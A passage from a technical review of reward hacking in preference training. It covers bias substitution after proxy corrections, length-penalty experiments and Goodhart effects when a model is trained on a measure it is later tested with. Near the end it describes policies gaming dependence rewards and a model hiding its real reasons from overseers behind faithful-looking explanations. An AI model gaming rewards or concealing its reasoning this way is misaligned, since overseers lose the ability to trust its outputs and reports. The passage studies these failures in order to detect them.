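Early in training, the policy's responses became more likely with the documents. After this levelled off, the gap between the two probabilities kept growing because the responses became less and less likely without the documents. A policy's reward can therefore keep rising without the policy using the documents any better. This policy's accuracy without documents stayed about the same, so it hadn't forgotten what it knew, and its gain in accuracy with documents suggests that it had also learned to use them better.

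Rewards of this kind may also favour text just because it is hard to guess. A random serial number is almost impossible to produce without the document but easy to copy from it, so quoting one could earn a high reward even if nobody asked for it. *LongR* (2026) tests this using a document with two random identifiers, and a quotation for each. Changing which identifier the question asked about also changed which quotation earned the higher reward. The reward therefore depended on the question as well as on how hard the text was to guess, at least in this controlled case. The test only compares the two rewards, so the irrelevant quotation may still earn something.

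Rewarding a policy for depending on a document doesn't help when the document is wrong. Removing the document shows how much the answer depends on it, but not whether the policy should have relied on it. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can penalise a policy for a correct answer that contradicts a mistaken document.

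## When removing one proxy moves the pressure to another

A reward model usually gives credit for several proxies at once. If a developer removes one, a policy can still exploit the others, and it may exploit them more than before. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues study this shift in optimisation pressure. They focus on corrections that subtract a measured bias from the score, which are simple enough to analyse exactly.

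### Zero reliance on the audit distribution

Describe each response by a list of features $\phi$, such as its length and how confident it sounds. Lamparth and colleagues define a reward model's linear reliance on these features as the weights that best predict its scores on the audit distribution:

$$g=\big(\mathbb E_{\mathrm{aud}}[\phi\phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb E_{\mathrm{aud}}[\phi\, r]$$

The weights $g_i$ are regression coefficients. Each is the change in the predicted score when feature $i$ rises by one unit and the other listed features stay the same. It is only a statistical stand-in for reliance, because calculating it doesn't involve altering any responses.

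The correction for feature $i$ is then

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-g_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

On the audit distribution, this sets the weight on feature $i$ to exactly zero, whether or not the correction works, and leaves every other weight unchanged.

The correction matters for its effect on the policy, so Lamparth and colleagues compare a policy trained on the corrected reward with one trained on the original. They ask whether the average true reward changed and whether the average of any other proxy did.

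| True reward | Other proxies unchanged | Another proxy changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

The outcome can also depend on the audit distribution, because the correction uses weights estimated from it. In one simulation, the score included both a proxy and its square, and changing the proxy's average in the audit data turned harmful substitution into contaminated success.

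### An example with length and confidence

Suppose the starting model's responses vary in length and stated confidence, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. The two follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of −0.5, so longer responses tend to be less confident. The reward model adds the two measurements, and the KL coefficient $\beta$ is 1.

Since the best policy weights the starting model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, a linear reward with weights $w$ moves the averages of a normal distribution by $\Sigma w/\beta$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, and leaves the spread unchanged. With the original weights of 1 and 1, the shift is

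$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.5\\-0.5&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Removing the length weight changes this to

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.5\\-0.5&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.5\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

Responses now end up shorter than the starting model's, and their confidence rises twice as much as before. The audit shows no reliance on length and unchanged reliance on confidence.

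Correcting for length made the policy's responses more confident, even though the reward model gives no more credit for confidence than before. Longer responses were less confident, so rewarding length had held confidence down. The policy's KL divergence from the starting model wouldn't reveal the change, since it is 0.5 with or without the correction.

A milder correction has a similar effect. Suppose the developer regresses the score on length alone, as in a linear version of the calibration by Huang and colleagues, and subtracts the fitted line. The slope is 0.5, so this leaves weights of 0.5 on length and 1 on confidence. Length then doesn't shift, but confidence shifts by 0.75, which is 50% more than without the correction.

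This result depends on the sign of the correlation. If the correlation were +0.5, the original reward would raise both features by 1.5, and the corrected reward would raise length by 0.5 and confidence by 1. Removing the credit for length would therefore reduce the drift in confidence. A correction for length makes a policy more confident only if length and confidence are negatively correlated in the starting model's responses.

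A length penalty might push models towards confident answers and flattery. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that models write longer, more hedged answers when they are uncertain, and that reward models favour confident ones. They also analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controlling for the model and the post. However, when the models gave a separate yes-or-no verdict, siding with the poster had no reliable association with response length.

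### A length penalty during training

To see whether substitution happens in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They subtracted a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from the reward and trained four policies at each level. They tested the policies on TriviaQA, which asks factual questions without answer choices, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. For each TriviaQA answer, the policy also stated the probability that the answer was correct.

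| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Right answers stated more confidently than wrong ones (AUROC) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Training without the penalty changed almost nothing except length, so preference training alone doesn't explain the damage. With the largest penalty, the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy was wide (0.29 to 0.52) but entirely below the interval without a penalty (0.53 to 0.58). The smaller penalty's effects on confidence and accuracy could be noise.

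Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful substitution, with pressure moving from length to confidence. The harm is fairly clear, since the gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43. The explanation is less clear, because lower accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that increase and higher confidence for only 0.04. A reward model that favours confident answers could explain the rise in confidence, but it doesn't obviously explain why the policy got more answers wrong.

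The penalty may have damaged accuracy directly. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) found that, in reinforcement learning for reasoning, larger length penalties made both response length and accuracy fall faster. The steady MMLU score is evidence against a general loss of ability, but MMLU is multiple-choice, so a policy that has learned to write too little can still pick the right letter.

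The policies may also have refused more questions, but the researchers did not measure refusals. They consider an increase unlikely, partly because they graded answers against known correct ones, but that method would also count a refusal as wrong. They also cite earlier work in which a policy trained with the same kind of penalty became overcautious and refused too often.

Training a policy with only the length penalty, without a reward model, would help separate these explanations. If its confidence rose and its accuracy fell as much as they did in the experiment, the reward model's preference for confidence could not be the cause. The experiment used one policy model, one reward model and one set of prompts, and limited responses to 256 tokens, so repeating it with other models would also help.

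Sycophancy did not follow the pattern in the Reddit data. When a user questioned a correct answer, the policy switched to a wrong one 58% of the time without a penalty, 65% with the smaller penalty and 60% with the larger. None of these differences was significant.

### Re-tests of published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested Huang and colleagues' length calibration and Fein and colleagues' direction removal. Each of five reward models picked the best of 64 responses from a small Llama model. The table first gives the average correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt. It then gives the length-adjusted win rate of responses chosen with each correction against those chosen without it.

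| Reward model | Correlation, original | After calibration | After direction removal | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, direction removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI Llama, 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama, 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen, 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
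| Skywork Qwen, 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Calibration reduced the average absolute correlation across all prompts together from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-64 selection only compares answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the average absolute correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. It also rose on grade-school mathematics, where the accuracy of the AllenAI model's choices fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

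Even the correlation between score and length within prompts was a poor guide to win rate. After direction removal, the AllenAI model's scores had almost no correlation with length, yet its win rate was the worst in the table. The smallest Skywork model had the largest remaining correlation after calibration, but its win rate improved.

Most of these win rates are within two points of 50%, and the adjustment for length is imperfect. In earlier work that Lamparth and colleagues cite, one model's length-adjusted win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on how long it was told to make its answers. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure other proxies in these tests, so the failures could be overcorrection or substitution. Fein is an author of both papers, though Fein's own method had the lowest win rate.

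*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) shows more directly how a policy can exploit whatever a correction leaves behind. In one experiment on competition mathematics, a frozen critic scored each response, and the researchers subtracted a fitted length curve from its scores at four strengths. With no correction, responses became 35.2% shorter during training. As the correction grew stronger, the change in length was −4.2%, +12.8%, and, at full strength, +33.6%. The full correction had replaced an incentive to write less with an incentive to write more, even though neither shorter nor longer responses were more likely to be correct.

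Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. In five of them, true reward fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these, Huang and Fein, comes from the re-tests. Another twelve reported better policies but did not track enough other proxies to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on a policy's true reward. None of the 30 measured confidence in the responses of a trained policy.

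The published evidence for the other 25 corrections fits more than one outcome, so it doesn't show that they failed. One of them illustrates the risk. Its developers reweighted a reward model's training data to reduce bias, and accuracy on one set of easy safety comparisons fell by 44 points. They traced the fall to the method giving less weight to pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal.

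### What an audit can't distinguish

The paper's main theorem compares four situations in which the same correction leads to different outcomes: success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. It states that every score a developer could calculate from the audit distribution, including ranking accuracy, win rate and correlation with length, can be identical in all four situations, even if the developer knows the true reward of every audited response.

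The proof uses three features: length, confidence and quality. True reward is quality alone, while the reward model adds up all three. In the audit data the features are independent, and the correction removes the weight on length. Only the starting policy differs between the four situations. In its responses, length has a correlation of $\rho_c$ with confidence and $\rho_q$ with quality, so the correction changes average confidence by $-\rho_c/\beta$ and average quality by $-\rho_q/\beta$. With $\beta=1$:

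| $\rho_c$ | $\rho_q$ | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The argument is simple and convincing. The outcome depends on how length varies with other features in the starting policy's responses, and the audit data contain no information about that.

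The label "substitution" is odd here, though, because in that row the increase in confidence shrinks from 1.5 to 1 after the correction, so the policy exploits confidence less. The paper's definition counts a change in either direction as substitution. Making $\rho_c$ negative would fix this, because the increase would then grow from 0.5 to 1, as in the earlier example, and the proof would be unaffected.

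The theorem also requires the audit data to differ from the starting policy's own responses. Lamparth and colleagues point out that if the data are those responses, and $\beta$ is known, a developer can estimate the outcome without training anything, by weighting each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ so that the sample represents the optimised policy. This works only for mild optimisation. In the example with length and confidence, 10,000 responses weighted this way are equivalent to about 3,700 drawn from the optimised policy. With $\beta=0.2$, they are equivalent to less than one, because the policy moves to responses that the starting policy almost never writes.

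Ordinary audits still have some value despite the theorem. In one study that the paper cites, researchers trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and optimised policies against them. The models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N selection and 0.61 with those of PPO. Although an audit can't show that a correction succeeded, it can help predict how a reward model will perform.

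### Measuring the optimised policy

A companion theorem states that a developer can distinguish the outcomes by also measuring the responses of the policies trained with and without the correction. This is nearly true by definition, because changes in those responses define the outcomes. However, the theorem's assumptions are difficult to satisfy.

The theorem assumes that the developer can measure true reward. In the length-penalty experiment, a researcher who measured it with MMLU would have found no harm. The theorem also assumes a complete list of the other proxies, which someone has to write. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. That minimum list omits refusals, the problem that the same kind of length penalty left behind in earlier work they cite.

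Automated searches can suggest more candidate proxies. Another group searched for biases in the Skywork reward model that Lamparth and colleagues used. The model rewarded 10 of the 17 features they tested even though a language-model judge rated those 10 unfavourably. These included triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official. No search can show that the list is complete, so a developer can claim only to have found no substitution among the features measured.

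It can also be unclear which features are proxies. Under the paper's definition, a feature is a proxy only if it carries no information about true reward once the prompt and the other features are known. But stated confidence helped predict which TriviaQA answers were correct. If this also holds among different answers to the same question, confidence isn't a proxy by that definition, and the experiment may instead be a case of overcorrection. Lamparth and colleagues treat confidence as a proxy, which is reasonable in practice, but the classification then depends partly on a judgment that the theorem takes as given.

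Averages can also hide a problem. A policy that became overconfident on half of its answers and too cautious on the rest could have the same average confidence as before. In finite samples, every average also changes a little by chance. If a developer tests 20 independent features at the 5% level and none has changed, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to have changed.

Despite these limits, measuring the policy is much more informative than repeating the audit. Lamparth and colleagues ask anyone who claims to have corrected a bias to do four things:

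- Optimise a policy against the corrected reward, by best-of-N selection or a short training run, and report the changes in true reward and in the features. The judge of true reward should be independent of the reward used in training.
- Report the changes in proxies that the correction did not target.
- Report the spread of the scores before and after. Doubling every score leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on the policy as halving $\beta$.
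- Repeat the test with at least two starting policies from different model families.

If true reward falls, they also recommend trying weaker versions of the correction. If a weaker version does better than no correction, the original was too strong. If none does, the correction is probably removing useful information.

Most research groups could probably meet these requirements. The paper's training experiments each ran on a single GPU, and best-of-N selection needs no training.

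### Gradient and attention penalties

Nobody appears to have tested for bias substitution after applying a gradient or attention penalty to a reward model, so any claim about its likely effects is an inference. There is more reason to expect substitution with gradient penalties than with attention penalties.

Subtracting a bias doesn't change the reward model's other weights, but a gradient penalty acts during training, so they can rise to compensate. This is desirable if those weights are on the evidence the model should use. But suppose the earlier two-weight example also had a second decoy that nobody had marked. With the same weight decay and no penalty, each of the three features gets a weight of 0.32. Penalising the marked decoy with a strength of 10 almost eliminates its weight, but the weights of the core feature and the unmarked decoy both rise to 0.47. The reward model therefore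 relies more on the unmarked decoy even before a policy has begun to exploit it.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes a "Whac-a-Mole" effect, documented in image classifiers in 2023, in which reducing reliance on one shortcut increases reliance on another. It notes that in practice any set of edited training examples covers only some of the shortcuts in the data, and a set of masks has the same limitation. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that most evaluations check only for shortcuts researchers already know about.

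Policy training could then add the effect from the Gaussian example, though this effect may matter less for proxies that a mask can cover. Length correlates with hedging, detail and many other features, so removing the credit for length affects them too. A stock opening phrase can probably appear in almost any response, so it should correlate less with other features. If it didn't correlate with them at all, removing the credit for the phrase would leave their averages unchanged in the Gaussian model.

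The prediction is less certain for attention penalties, because a model can change its attention without changing what its output depends on. In that case, every proxy, including the targeted one, may keep its influence. If the penalty does reduce reliance on one proxy, the same reasoning applies as for a gradient penalty.

The policy-side test only compares policies trained with and without a constraint, so it doesn't depend on how the constraint works. Developers could also apply it to dependence rewards. Yu and colleagues' reward for depending on the order of reasoning steps raised accuracy on new puzzles but also raised sycophancy. With accuracy as the true reward, this result would count as contaminated success.

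### Training on a measure and testing with it

A developer who trains a model to score well on a measure of its reliance on a proxy can't use the same measure to check the result. Any measure contains some error, and training favours models whose reliance the measure underestimates as well as models that rely on the proxy less.

For example, suppose that across many possible models, a measure equals true reliance plus an independent error, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Among models that score 2 below average on the measure, true reliance is on average only 1 below, so half of the apparent improvement is error. With gradient descent, error can account for more than half, because gradient descent searches for such errors.

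Measures that alter the input have this problem too. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) examined a score called comprehensiveness, which is how much a model's confidence drops when the words that supposedly explain its prediction are removed. If confidence falls from 0.7 to 0.4, the score is 0.3. The researchers wrapped existing models in a simple algorithm that raised such scores to nearly their maximum. The algorithm left the predictions and explanations for the original inputs unchanged, so the gain came only from how the model behaved on altered inputs. A policy could in principle do the same to a dependence reward by giving a different answer whenever it detects that its document is missing.

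*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) raises a related concern about training models to explain themselves faithfully. A model might learn to give faithful explanations except where people would disapprove of its real reasons. It could still score well on average while hiding its reasons in the cases that matter most for oversight.

The natural response is to keep a separate measure out of training and use it only for testing, as Ferreira and colleagues did with their text classifiers. Lamparth and colleagues cite another case, in which a weak language model graded responses against a list of criteria during training. A panel of stronger judges rejected 39% of the criteria the weak model newly credited early in training and 65% by the end, an increase that the weak model's scores alone would not have shown.

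A held-out measure helps only if its errors differ from those of the training measure. In the numerical example, if the two measures' errors are independent, the held-out measure gives the correct average improvement of 1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it gives 1.8, which is almost as misleading as the training measure. Integrated gradients would therefore be a doubtful check on a model trained with a gradient penalty, because both depend on derivatives of the same network. Changing the proxy in real responses is a better check, provided training did not use the same kind of edit.

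A held-out measure also loses its independence if developers keep choosing the settings that do best on it. Even if no gradient passes through the measure, repeated selection favours models that happen to exploit its errors. Developers who tune a constraint over many runs therefore need one measure for choosing between versions and another for the final test.
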